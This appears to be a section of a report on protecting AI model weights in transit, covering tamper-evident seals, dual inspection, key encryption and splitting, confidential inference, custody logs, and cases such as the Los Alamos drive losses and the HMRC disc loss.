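In 2004, Appel saw poll workers seal ballot cartridges with numbered plastic straps. The workers were supposed to write the numbers on each precinct's official report. According to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, a colleague later obtained dozens of these reports, and about half had no number. If nobody records a seal's number, inspectors can't use it to tell whether the seal has been replaced, however well the seal is made.

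Appel later gave a critical report to the court in a case about the machines. The state responded by adding seals (three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap) in addition to the plastic strap, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*. All were of types that Johnston and Garcia had already described as easy to defeat. Appel concluded in the published case study that New Jersey's seal protocols had been "not at all effective" (abstract in Schneier, *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, 2011).

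More seals could have made inspection worse, because each type needs its own training and takes time to check. Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes Avi Rubin, another computer security researcher, who believed he could tell whether someone had peeled off a piece of tape and put it back, but only with great effort and concentration. He did not see election judges take that kind of care.

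A data center's receiving dock has some advantages over a polling place. The company can employ the same inspectors all year, choose one type of seal and delay unloading until they finish inspecting. But the dock may be just as busy, and the inspectors may go for years without seeing real tampering.

### Better inspectors

At Los Alamos, Johnston found that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, most often a change in how people install or inspect the seal. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. He recommended teaching inspectors about the likely attacks on the seal they use and letting them practice on samples of attacked seals.

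One of the team's side projects suggests that having a genuine example to compare against helps too. The researchers counterfeited clay seal impressions with materials available in the ancient world and asked volunteers to spot the fakes. The volunteers, who weren't told what to look for, were wrong nearly a third of the time and called too many genuine impressions fake. But the counterfeits were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals, which someone could notice by putting the two side by side. Johnston observed that modern inspectors rarely have a genuine seal for comparison. An AI company could fix that cheaply by keeping a reference seal and a set of opened ones at each dock.

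Training inspectors does not help if the inspector is the thief. In Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), Appel asked whom a seal is supposed to convince. Election officials have a stake in the result, so their own inspection cannot reassure the losing candidate. In the polling places of the 1890s, witnesses from every party watched the ballot box all day, so no seals were needed. A seal is a substitute for this constant view by people with opposing interests when nobody can stay and watch.

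A reader replying to Appel suggested that each party apply its own seal and check it afterward. That would suit shipments of weights. The sending and receiving sites, or two departments, could each seal the case and send someone to examine the seal on arrival. A corrupt inspector would then have to get past a seal that someone else controls. The reader wanted at least three parties, because one might falsely report a broken seal to void an election. For a company, a false report causes only a delay and an investigation, so two should be enough.

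Johnston's team also tried a different kind of seal. A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until the inspection, which gives the intruder time to remove it. The team's "anti-evidence" seals store information showing that nobody has opened the container, and erase it at the first opening. Johnston described a prototype, with less than $8 of parts, that displays a code when someone opens the container. The correct code changes over time in a way outsiders cannot predict, and opening the container erases the future codes. An inspector who skipped the inspection would have no code to report. The claims of better security come from the seals' inventors, but the idea is sound, and a tamper-responding device erases its keys in much the same way.

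### Seals with fingerprints

Serial numbers are easy to read, which also makes them easy to imitate. Some seals instead contain a random pattern that even the manufacturer cannot deliberately reproduce. The sender photographs the pattern, and the recipient photographs it again and compares the two images. Johnston described fiber-optic seals that work this way. The inspector photographs the end of a bundle of fibers, and a later photograph will not match if someone has cut or replaced the bundle.

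Researchers call an object with such a pattern a physical unclonable function, or PUF. One common type scatters laser light into a grainy image called a speckle pattern. The two photographs are never identical, because the camera may be closer or slightly turned the second time. *Fast and Robust Speckle Pattern Authentication by Scale Invariant Feature Transform algorithm* (2025) applies a standard image-matching method that picks out distinctive points that remain recognizable when the image changes in size or orientation.

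*Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes fingerprinting chips that carry light by building tiny optical structures into them during manufacture. Companies could then check a chip at several points in the supply chain by shining light on it, without damaging it. The method has only been designed and simulated, so its error rate at a real receiving dock is unknown.

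Suppose, for example, that software turns each photograph of a seal into 200 independent bits. Two photographs of the same seal differ in 20% of the bits on average, because of dust and lighting, while photographs of different seals differ in 50%. If the software accepts pairs that differ in at most 35% of bits, a randomly chosen wrong seal will pass about once in 70,000 tries, and a genuine one will fail less than once in a million. Real patterns have fewer independent bits than the image suggests, and dirt or a scratch can push a genuine seal past the limit. A company should ask how often wrong seals pass and how often genuine ones fail, with both rates measured on seals that have been shipped by truck.

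Even an excellent match proves only that it is the same seal. If someone can take the seal off and put it back intact, the fingerprint will still match. The pattern therefore has to change when someone opens the container, as a fiber bundle's does when someone cuts it. Similarly, a fingerprint on a chip could expose a substituted chip but not an extra component elsewhere on the board.

### What a second inspector adds

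Suppose that an inspector notices an opened seal with probability 0.6, and so misses 40% of openings. If a second inspector is equally good and judges independently, the chance that both miss an opening is:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%

The pair catches 84% of openings, compared with 60% for one person. This assumes that the second inspector really looks. Often the first one says "looks fine" and the other agrees, particularly if the first is more senior or a truck is waiting. Let *c* be the probability that the second inspector simply copies the first. Then:

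P(both miss) = 0.4 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.4] = 0.16 + 0.24*c*

| Chance that the second inspector copies the first | Openings that the pair misses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 40% |

The formula has the same form as the one for corrupt couriers, but the probability that the second inspector copies the first replaces the correlation. If the second inspector always copies, the company pays two people to detect no more tampering than one would.

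Preventing one inspector from copying the other's judgment is fairly easy. Each can examine the seal alone and write down a judgment before they talk, and either one can stop the delivery. Openings that leave little trace are harder to deal with, because both inspectors will tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that half of all openings are crude and each inspector notices 90% of them, while the other half are skillful and each inspector notices 30%. Each inspector still notices 60% on average, but two fully independent inspectors now both miss 25% of openings, instead of the 16% they would miss if all openings were equally easy to notice. A second person with the same training can do little about the skillful openings, but a different method, such as matching photographs, might help.

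Letting either inspector stop a delivery also increases false alarms. If each wrongly suspects 5% of intact seals, the pair will suspect almost 10%. In 1,000 shipments with one real opening, they would raise about 97 false alarms and have an 84% chance of catching the real one. After that many false alarms, inspectors may examine the next suspicious seal less carefully. A quick follow-up check, such as comparing the seal with a photograph taken before departure, would help keep them attentive.

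The detection rate of 0.6 is only an illustration, and a company should measure its own by slipping opened packages into normal deliveries without warning the inspectors. About 90 such packages would be enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The tests also give inspectors something to find, which is useful because real tampering is rare.

### After a mismatch

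When a U.S. Navy unit suspects tampering, it wraps and seals the item with all its packaging and locks it in the most secure storage available. Nobody may use or disturb the item until the NSA sends instructions. The unit reports the incident within 24 hours, describing the damage, the method of shipment and where the package came from. It tells only people who need to know about the incident.

A separate procedure applies when a unit mistakenly opens a package meant for someone else. The unit must immediately check the contents against the list, reseal the package and send it on with a note signed by the manager and a witness. The intended recipient then knows why the seal was broken and which two people to ask about it.

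An AI company cannot refer a suspicious seal to the NSA, so it should decide in advance who will judge one. That person should not work for the receiving site, because staff there may want to put the equipment into service quickly. The company should also keep the packaging, since it may be the only evidence of what happened.

When a seal looks suspicious, the company's options depend on what the package contains. If the drive was encrypted and its key has not left the sender, the company can withhold the key. If the weights were readable, the company has to assume that someone has a permanent copy. A suspicious seal on a new server is much less serious, because the company can refuse to install the machine and lose only some money and time.

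Seals are therefore most useful on equipment that contains no secrets yet. The Navy's wrapping rules instead give such equipment less protection, requiring only one wrapper if it is unclassified and has no keys loaded. An AI company would do better to seal new servers at least as carefully as drives. It would still have to check each server's identity electronically, because an attacker may have planted something in the server before it was sealed.

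## Encrypting the contents and sending the keys separately

A seal can show that someone opened a case, but by then the weights may already have been copied to another drive. The sender therefore encrypts the weights with a secret key before shipping the drive, so that a thief who takes or copies the drive without the key gets only what looks like random data. This works only if a thief can't get both the drive and the key, so the main task is keeping them apart.

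### Three layers of keys

A common choice of cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with a 256-bit key. The key takes up only 32 bytes, but a thief trying to guess it would face 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. The company can therefore concentrate on guarding the key instead of 2 TB of weights. It can put the key in a tamper-responding device, divide it among several people, or withhold it until the drive has arrived. However, the key is short enough for a dishonest employee to copy onto a slip of paper.

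Large systems usually have three layers:

- A **data key** encrypts the weights. Each drive should have its own, so that one leaked key exposes only one drive.
- A **key-encryption key** encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can then travel on the drive, because it is useless without the key-encryption key.
- A **hardware security module (HSM)** holds the key-encryption key in a protected enclosure and never gives it out. A server that needs to read the drive sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which checks that the server has permission, decrypts the data key and returns it.

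The middle layer lets the company replace the key-encryption key by re-encrypting a few bytes per drive instead of terabytes of weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that when an HSM holds the key, a thief can read the weights without knowing the key if they have permission to use it. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account at a cloud provider could edit the permissions and use the key service to decrypt the weights. Changing those permissions should therefore require dual authorization.

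### The Navy's separation rules

The U.S. Navy requires its units to ship disks of encrypted keys separately from the key-encryption keys that unlock them. Keys also travel in different packages from the equipment that uses them, if the two can be separated. Units normally zeroize equipment (erase its keys) before shipping it. They may ship it with keys loaded only if they cannot remove the keys.

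Some devices work only with an activation key, a small physical token, and a PIN. The token must travel separately unless it has not yet been set up or the unit has zeroized it. PINs and passwords may never travel with the equipment. If a unit must ship a device with its keys loaded, sending any of these items with it is a reportable incident. Because these items are kept separate, the Navy treats the device itself as unclassified.

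When a key processor (the device that generates and encrypts a unit's keys) fails, the operator may be unable to confirm that it is empty. If so, the unit sends the device without any tokens and writes on the transfer form that it could not zeroize the device, along with the error code.

For some related keys, the Navy asks only for separate packages within a shipment. This protects against a clerk who opens one package, but not against a thief who takes the whole truck. An AI company should send the key by a different route and, if possible, only after the recipient has inspected the drive, so that the key is never sent if the drive disappears.

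The Navy limits how many editions of a key can go in one package and staggers the rest, a practice that also needs some adaptation. The limit is usually four editions, or two for keys that change only once or twice a year. A package may hold any number of copies of the same edition, presumably because a thief gains little from a second copy.

A model is the closest equivalent of an edition for weights. A 245 TB drive could hold every model a company has ever trained, so a sensible limit would be one model per drive, however much space is left over.

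Splitting a single model across several drives is less reliable. Models often still work, though somewhat worse, after researchers remove some of their layers, so a thief with most of a model might be able to make up for the missing part with further training. Splitting works better if each drive has its own data key and the sender releases no keys until every drive has arrived.

### Splitting a key among people

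If the key is cut in half so that no one person carries all of it, each carrier has far fewer possibilities left to search. Knowing half of a four-digit code reduces the possibilities from 10,000 to 100. Knowing half of a 128-bit key leaves 2⁶⁴ possibilities, which a well-funded attacker could search. Knowing half of a 256-bit key leaves 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to search but gives much less margin against future attacks.

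A better method is to make two components that are each as long as the key. Suppose the key is 4719. The sender picks a random number, say 8265, and subtracts it from the key digit by digit without borrowing, which gives 6554. One courier carries 8265 and the other carries 6554. Adding the digits without carrying gives 4719 again, but either number alone leaves all 10,000 possible keys equally likely. Real systems do the same with bits.

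If either component is lost, however, the key is lost too. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a solution known as secret sharing. In a two-of-three scheme, any two of the three people can recover the key, but one person alone learns nothing about it. This works because two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

To keep the numbers small, suppose the key is 7, and replace every result by its remainder after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2. The sender picks a random slope, here 3, and gives each person a point on the line 7 + 3*x*:

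| Person | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

A and C can recover the key together. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, the share changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 6 modulo 11. Dividing by the two steps gives a slope of 3. Going back one step from A's share, to *x* = 0, gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7.

Working alone, B knows only that the line passes through 2 at *x* = 2. The key could be 0 with a slope of 1, or 1 with a slope of 6. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, so B has learned nothing about the key. For a real 256-bit key, the sender would use a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 11.

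Sharing has a cost, because there are now three pairs of people who could conspire instead of one. Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt and a 1% chance of losing a share, all independently:

| Scheme | Chance that corrupt holders can recover the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One person holds the key | 1% | 1% |
| Two components, both needed | 0.01% | 1.99% |
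| Two-of-three shares | 0.03% | 0.03% |

For a shipment, splitting the key into two components is usually the better choice. The sender still has the key, so losing a component only means making another trip. Two-of-three sharing is better suited to backing up a key-encryption key, because losing that key could make every drive unreadable.

Neither scheme protects the key once people combine the pieces, because the whole key then exists in one place. That place should be inside an HSM. The HSM should also generate the key, since anyone who made it by hand could remember it.

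### How the payment industry ships keys

Banks and payment processors have the same problem with the keys that protect customers' PINs. The payment card industry's security council sets out their rules in the *PCI PIN Security Requirements* (version 3.1, March 2021). According to the blog post *PCI 2025 annual report*, the council plans to merge this standard into a new one on key management operations.

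Under the *PIN Security Requirements*, the components of a key must travel through different channels, such as different courier companies. Sending them on different days through the same channel is not enough. This requirement is a sensible addition to the Navy's staggered shipments, since a dishonest courier employee could take one component on Monday and the other on Thursday.

PCI SSC's *Modifications to PCI PIN Security Requirements* (2018) summarizes a revision that lets companies seal printed key components in numbered, tamper-evident packaging immediately after printing. The printer must be under dual control and off the network. Recipients check the packages' serial numbers before using the key.

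Companies may also ship an HSM with secret keys already inside, which the Navy would normally avoid. The HSM must then require dual control to start, and whatever provides that control, such as a pair of tokens, must travel by another channel. The recipient inspects the HSM for tampering.

An AI company may find this system easier to copy than the Navy's, because it works with commercial couriers. No courier has a whole key, so nobody needs to watch the courier constantly. Dual control over the key replaces two-person integrity (TPI) during transit. But banks mainly face criminals, and they can replace a key they suspect is compromised. A foreign intelligence service might be able to recruit people at two courier companies, so a company protecting weights against such an attacker should carry at least one key component itself.

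### Does an encrypted drive still need a courier?

If the weights are encrypted and the key has not left the building, a company could apparently mail the drive and risk losing only the price of the drive. The Navy accepts this reasoning for a device without its activation token, but it still handles disks of encrypted keys as Secret.

Encryption protects the weights if the thief is a stranger with no way to get the key. But the key has to exist at both ends, because the sender encrypts the weights and the recipient decrypts them. An engineer at either site could copy the key and pass it to an accomplice, who would then need only a few minutes with the drive.

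Suppose the key leaks in one shipment out of 100, and an attacker copies a couriered drive in one out of 100. If the two events are independent, both happen in one shipment out of 10,000. An intelligence service can probably copy a mailed drive whenever it wants, which would raise the risk back to one in 100, the rate at which the key leaks.

The encryption may also be faulty. Many solid-state drives encrypt their own contents. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University reported serious flaws in several popular models from Crucial and Samsung. On some of them, the data key did not depend on the user's password. The drive's firmware checked the password before unlocking the data, so the researchers could change the firmware to accept any password. On another model, an old, unprotected copy of the key could remain in the drive's memory after the user set a password.

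Windows made the problem worse because its BitLocker feature relied on the drive's own encryption if the drive supported it. Many users therefore had no second layer of protection.

The manufacturers released firmware updates for some of the drives, and in 2019 Microsoft changed BitLocker to use its own software encryption by default on newly encrypted drives. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, has since developed an open design called L.O.C.K. that keeps data keys away from the drive's main firmware. The Radboud study covered consumer drives, so it is not evidence of flaws in current data-center models. But a buyer can rarely check a drive's encryption from the outside, so a company should encrypt the weights in software before writing them to the drive and treat the drive's own encryption as an extra layer.

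Encryption hides data but does not necessarily prove where they came from, so substitution needs a separate safeguard. With ordinary disk encryption, altered data often decrypt to garbage without triggering an error, and an attacker could replace the latest weights with an older encrypted copy. The sender can make both detectable by signing a hash of the data together with a shipment number.

However, a signature on the data does not prove that the drive is genuine. An attacker could swap the drive for a lookalike whose malicious firmware would run when staff plugged it into a server that handles weights, so someone still has to keep the real drive in sight.

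### Ciphertext that someone keeps for later

A thief who copies an encrypted drive can keep the copy until someone finds a way to decrypt it. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

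The warning followed discoveries at AI companies. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

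VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This report is too vague to show which shipments would be at risk.

Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common way for two computers to agree on a key, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He based this on which algorithms the NSA told operators to watch for. *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, draws a similar conclusion about some elliptic curves. Neither the government nor the labs have confirmed these conclusions.

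If they are right, the drive is probably still safe, because AES does not use elliptic curves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on AES, but it works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one and does not affect any system in use.

The greater danger is in how the key is sent. Suppose a company ships a drive encrypted with AES and then sends the data key over the internet, protected by elliptic-curve cryptography. An attacker who copied the drive and recorded the message could read the weights if they ever broke that cryptography. The company can instead protect the message with a post-quantum method, or have couriers deliver the key in person so that there is no message to record.

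How much this risk matters depends on how long the weights need to stay secret. Bellovin noted that the NSA, unlike most people, has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. Most commercial weights will probably lose their value much sooner, as better models replace them and other companies release comparable ones for free. The risk is greater for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because it could still do so years later.

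### Weights that only approved hardware can read

A company can reduce the problem by keeping readable weights on fewer drives. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic described a way to do this while running a model, called confidential inference. The weights stay encrypted in storage and can be decrypted only by a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the computer's operating system cannot read.

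To load a model, the system goes through five steps:

1. The server copies the encrypted weights into the protected area.
2. The hardware measures the program running there and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation. The statement includes a temporary public key.
3. The key service checks the signature, and checks that the program is one the company has approved.
4. If so, it decrypts the data key with its key-encryption key, re-encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
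5. The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The protection also has to cover the accelerators. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data inside the chip. With others, the main processor decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered this second approach vulnerable to some attacks.

For custody, the main benefit is that central storage, backups and the drives inside servers hold only encrypted weights, so a technician who removes a failed drive cannot read the weights on it. To preserve this protection, the approved program must never save decrypted weights to a local disk. Its developers have to guard against such saves because ordinary serving software may make them to load models faster.

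Training leaves a larger gap. Unless it also takes place in protected hardware, readable copies of the weights exist before the company encrypts them for use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advised destroying those copies afterward. Until the company does, a thief can try to steal them without attacking the protected system.

The key service also needs protection. For models at SL4 or SL5, RAND's recommendations effectively require it to run inside the protected hardware, so that the key never leaves that hardware. For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggested keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. The company could have two people bring it online each time.

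Attestation also depends on the secrecy of the signing keys built into each processor. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one, and the key service may then send that machine the data key.

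The attack requires physical access, so confidential inference shifts some of the custody work from drives to servers. A server with no drives or weights can still hold a key that makes it trusted. The company should approve servers individually, and the key service should refuse any server that has been out of custody until someone inspects it and replaces its processor.

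## Custody logs, receipts and inventories

A key service can refuse a server that has been out of custody only if someone's records show the gap. In the US accounting system for communications-security (COMSEC) material, several people in different organizations keep overlapping records, so a gap stays hidden only if a thief falsifies all of the records or nobody compares them.

### One key tape, from transfer to inventory

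A key tape sent from one U.S. Navy unit to another has a serial number and an accountability code. A central office tracks code 1 items by serial number from production to destruction. It tracks code 2 items only by quantity, and it leaves the unit to track code 4 items after their first receipt. The code does not depend on how secret the item is, so even unclassified material can have the strictest code.

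An AI company should use the equivalent of code 1 for its drives and new servers, because counting 40 drives would not reveal that someone had swapped one for a lookalike.

Under the U.S. Navy's 2017 rules, the tape's records build up in five steps:

1. The sender fills in a transfer report on a standard form, the SF-153. It lists the tape, its serial number and code, the sender and the recipient. A paper copy travels with the package, and electronic copies go to the recipient and the central office.
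2. After the arrival check, the account manager or an alternate signs for the contents, along with a second authorized person.
3. Within three business days, the recipient sends a receipt to the sender and the central office. The sender remains accountable for the tape until then.
4. When the manager issues the tape to a user, the user signs a hand receipt. Top-secret material needs two signatures.
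5. Twice a year, the manager or an alternate looks at the tape with a witness and checks its serial number.

Each report has a transaction number made up of the account number, the date and a sequence number, so a missing report leaves a gap in the sequence. The two signatures on the receipt confirm only that the package arrived, not that two people watched the tape afterward.

If no receipt arrives, the sender sends reminders called tracers 30, 40 and 50 days after shipment. The recipient must answer each one more urgently than the last. If the recipient still hasn't replied 60 days after the first tracer, which is 90 days after shipment, the sender reports a security incident.

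The central office also checks each unit's records twice a year. The unit sends its list of holdings within 30 days of a request, even if it hasn't finished the physical count. The office compares the list with its own database and returns the differences. An item is "short" if it appears only in the office's records and "excess" if it appears only in the unit's. The unit has 90 days to explain every difference, and it must separately confirm that it has finished the physical count. Most units also compare records with the office every month.

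The central office holds neither the tape nor the hand receipts, so its staff can't steal the tape and have little reason to cover for someone who does. A thief in the unit could try to explain the missing tape with a false transfer, but the supposed recipient wouldn't confirm it. A false destruction report would need two people's signatures and usually the commanding officer's as well. The unit also can't write off the tape without approval from a higher authority.

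The physical count has exceptions that an AI company should not copy. The manager may count equipment from its receipt if it has been at a repair shop for less than a year. Units are also not allowed to open a device to check that its cryptographic component is inside, so they assume it is there if the device works. Under similar rules, a company could list a failed drive as present for months after a repair contractor had lost it.

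The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020) describes outside audits of every account every 24 months, including a full inventory. The auditors usually give about 45 days' notice, which is enough time to return a borrowed item, but they can also arrive unannounced.

### The carrier's record

The SF-153 shows who sent the package and who received it, but not who handled it on the way. Under rules from the Defense Investigative Service (1986), a Signature and Tally Record (DD Form 1907) tracked this for each Secret shipment that traveled with a commercial carrier. The shipper entered details such as the sender, recipient, route and weight. Everyone who then took custody added their name, company, location and signature, with the date and time.

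Before each handover, the carrier's employee had to identify the next person and verify their clearance. An employee who stored the shipment overnight also had to sign for it. Flight crews did not sign, and nobody had to watch the shipment during the flight if it was in a compartment that unauthorized people could not reach.

The form had five copies. The shipper kept one at the start and got another back from the recipient, who also kept one. The final carrier kept one and attached the remaining copy, with all the signatures, to the paperwork it submitted for payment. This gave the carrier a good reason to collect every signature.

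An AI company could likewise make a freight company's payment depend on a complete custody record. The AI company should also get a copy of the record directly from the recipient, since a dishonest freight company could alter its own copy.

### What a useful log contains

A custody log for drives and servers can be short. These fields cover most of what an investigator would need:

| Field | What it can reveal |
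|---|---|
| Entry number | Someone removed an entry |
| Serial number of the item | Someone swapped the item |
| Coded description of the contents, and whether they are encrypted | How serious a loss would be |
| Time and place of the handover | A period when nobody was responsible |
| Names and signatures of those releasing and receiving the item | A handover that only one side acknowledges |
| Seal number and condition, checked at each handover | Someone may have opened the case |
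| Expected arrival time | The shipment is overdue |

Records should identify each drive's contents by a code, because a list of which drives hold which models would be very useful to a thief. Similarly, the U.S. Navy requires a classification of at least Confidential for reports that show when classified keys take effect.

Corrections should leave the original entry visible. On a Navy inventory, the manager and witness draw a line through a wrong entry and initial it. Computer records must also preserve crossed-out items until the retention period ends. The Navy keeps many of its records for only about two years, but a company should keep custody records for as long as the weights would be worth stealing.

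The following sample shows an encrypted drive on a two-day trip. Two people sign on each side of every handover.

| Entry | Time | Place | Released by | Received by | Seal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | Site A | Vault staff | Couriers | 55120 |
| 2 | Monday 13:00 | Depot | Couriers | Depot staff | 55120 |
| 3 | Tuesday 07:00 | Depot | Depot staff | Couriers | 55210 |
| 4 | Tuesday 11:30 | Site B | Couriers | Receiving staff | 55210 |

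The seal number changes overnight, from 55120 to 55210. The couriers should have noticed on Tuesday morning, but they signed without looking at the previous entry. The staff at Site B would also miss the change if they compared the seal only with entry 3. They catch it because Site A sent them the original number separately.

Someone may have replaced the seal, or the staff at Site A may have swapped two digits when they wrote the number down. If the photograph taken at departure shows 55120, someone replaced the seal, and the log narrows the time of the replacement from more than 26 hours to the 18 hours at the depot. This assumes that the depot staff read the seal on Monday. If they copied the number from entry 1, someone could have replaced the seal earlier, while the couriers had the case.

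### How long a loss goes unnoticed

If a drive disappears at a random time and the next inventory always reveals the loss, the average delay before discovery is half the time between inventories. With an inventory every six months, that is three months. If each inventory fails to detect 10% of missing drives, the average rises to about 3.7 months, because some losses go unnoticed until a later inventory.

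The company can raise an alarm as soon as the receipt for a shipment is overdue. The table assumes the loss occurs at a random time during a two-day trip.

| Check | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory every six months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Inventory every month | 15 days | 30 days |
| Navy's first tracer, 30 days after shipment | 29 days | 30 days |
| Alarm one day after the expected arrival | 2 days | 3 days |

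The Navy's tracers are much too slow for weights because they allow for slow deliveries and mailed receipts. An AI company usually knows to within a few hours when a drive should arrive. The alarm for an overdue drive should go to someone outside both the sending and receiving teams, since either team might prefer to search for a few days before admitting that the drive is missing.

The average of three months also depends on thieves not knowing the inventory schedule. An employee who knows it can take a drive the day after a count and have almost six months before the next one. Worse, the employee can borrow the drive for an afternoon, copy it and put it back, and no scheduled inventory would detect it.

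Random checks are better than periodic full inventories at catching people who borrow drives. If staff check a random 5% of drives every working day, they do as much work as they would for a full inventory every 20 working days. They take longer to find a permanently missing drive, 20 working days on average compared with 10 for the full inventory. But someone who borrows a drive for a day has a 5% chance of getting caught, and the cumulative risk rises with every attempt. Software can also check the serial numbers of drives inside running servers every few minutes, so staff can concentrate on the drives on shelves.

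### Hash-chained logs

A paper log in a bound book is hard to alter without leaving traces. An electronic log is easier to search and share, but an administrator may be able to change an old entry without anyone noticing. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry's hash is computed from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

As a toy example, suppose each entry is a number, and we get its hash by multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 20, 41 and 15 give the hashes 20, 01 and 18. If someone later changes the 41 to 40, the hashes become 20, 00 and 15. The final hash has changed even though the final entry hasn't, so anyone who remembers the 18 can tell that the log was changed.

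It is easy to find another set of entries that gives 18 in this example. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding one is thought to be infeasible.

An administrator who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records with hashes in 1991, and their company later published a hash every week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. An AI company could send its latest hash to the other site and an outside auditor every hour, so that the administrator could secretly rewrite at most the last hour's entries.

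These safeguards don't ensure that an entry is true when it is written. Two technicians can record that they both watched a drive all afternoon even though one of them left for lunch, and the hash chain will preserve the false entry. Digital signatures don't prove that both were present, because one technician may have borrowed the other's security token. To find a false entry, the company has to compare the log with other evidence, such as door records, camera footage or the drive itself.

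### Three failures

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, staff went to secure two hard drives holding nuclear weapons data and found them missing from their vault. The laboratory took about three weeks to tell the Energy Department. On June 16, the drives turned up behind a photocopier. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, who reviewed the case for the energy secretary, criticized confused lines of authority over security.

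Staff with regular access to the vault did not have to sign a hand receipt when they took the drives out. The Energy Department had also dropped item-by-item accounting for most Secret documents in the early 1990s. Without a sign-out record, investigators had to reconstruct the drives' movements from interviews. They found no evidence of spying, but never publicly established who had left the drives behind the photocopier.

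Los Alamos had the opposite problem in 2004, when its inventory system listed two classified computer disks that investigators later concluded had never existed. Staff had entered barcodes for the disks, but nobody had made the disks themselves. An inventory that July appeared to show that they were missing. After a laser accident injured a student the same month, the director stopped almost all work at the laboratory, and some of it did not resume until early 2005. The US Government Accountability Office later reported estimates of the shutdown's cost ranging from about $120 million to $370 million.

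The inventory worked in this case because it exposed a difference between the records and what was on the shelves. The failure came earlier, when staff registered the disks. A hash-chained log would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. The Navy requires three signatures when a unit reports that it has generated a key, including one from the commanding officer or another responsible official. A company could reduce the risk of false entries more cheaply by having two people scan the actual drive before the system accepts its serial number.

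In October 2007, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, lost two discs holding the details of about 25 million people in families that received child benefit. A junior official had sent the discs to the National Audit Office through an internal mail service that did not track them, and they never arrived. They were password-protected but not encrypted.

The auditors were waiting for the data, so they noticed when the discs did not arrive, and the tax authority sent them a second set by tracked delivery. The authority's senior managers did not learn of the loss until November 8, three weeks after the official had sent the first discs. Kieran Poynter, who led the official review, concluded in 2008 that the loss had been entirely avoidable.

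The tax authority had no transfer record, no receipt and no alarm for overdue shipments. The recipient complained, but the staff who handled the complaint treated the problem as a late delivery. An alarm for overdue shipments therefore needs a rule specifying who must be notified, and sending a replacement should never close the case.

### The internet's root signing key

The best public example of a working custody record comes from the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A security extension, DNSSEC, lets computers check digital signatures on the system's answers, and all these signatures ultimately depend on one key, the root key signing key (KSK). The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) keeps this key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California.

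About four times a year, ICANN staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to use the key. *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) specified these meetings before the first one, including who may enter each security zone and how many people each ceremony needs. Seven volunteers at each site hold the means to activate the HSMs, and at least three must take part.

Every step of the ceremony follows a written script. ICANN publishes the planned script and a second version with handwritten notes from the ceremony, so anyone can see where the participants departed from the plan. IANA, the ICANN function that manages the key, lists both versions on its page *Root KSK Ceremony 25*, along with a hash of the signing computer's operating system. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 49* also includes an annotated script and camera footage from a separate administrative ceremony for routine maintenance.

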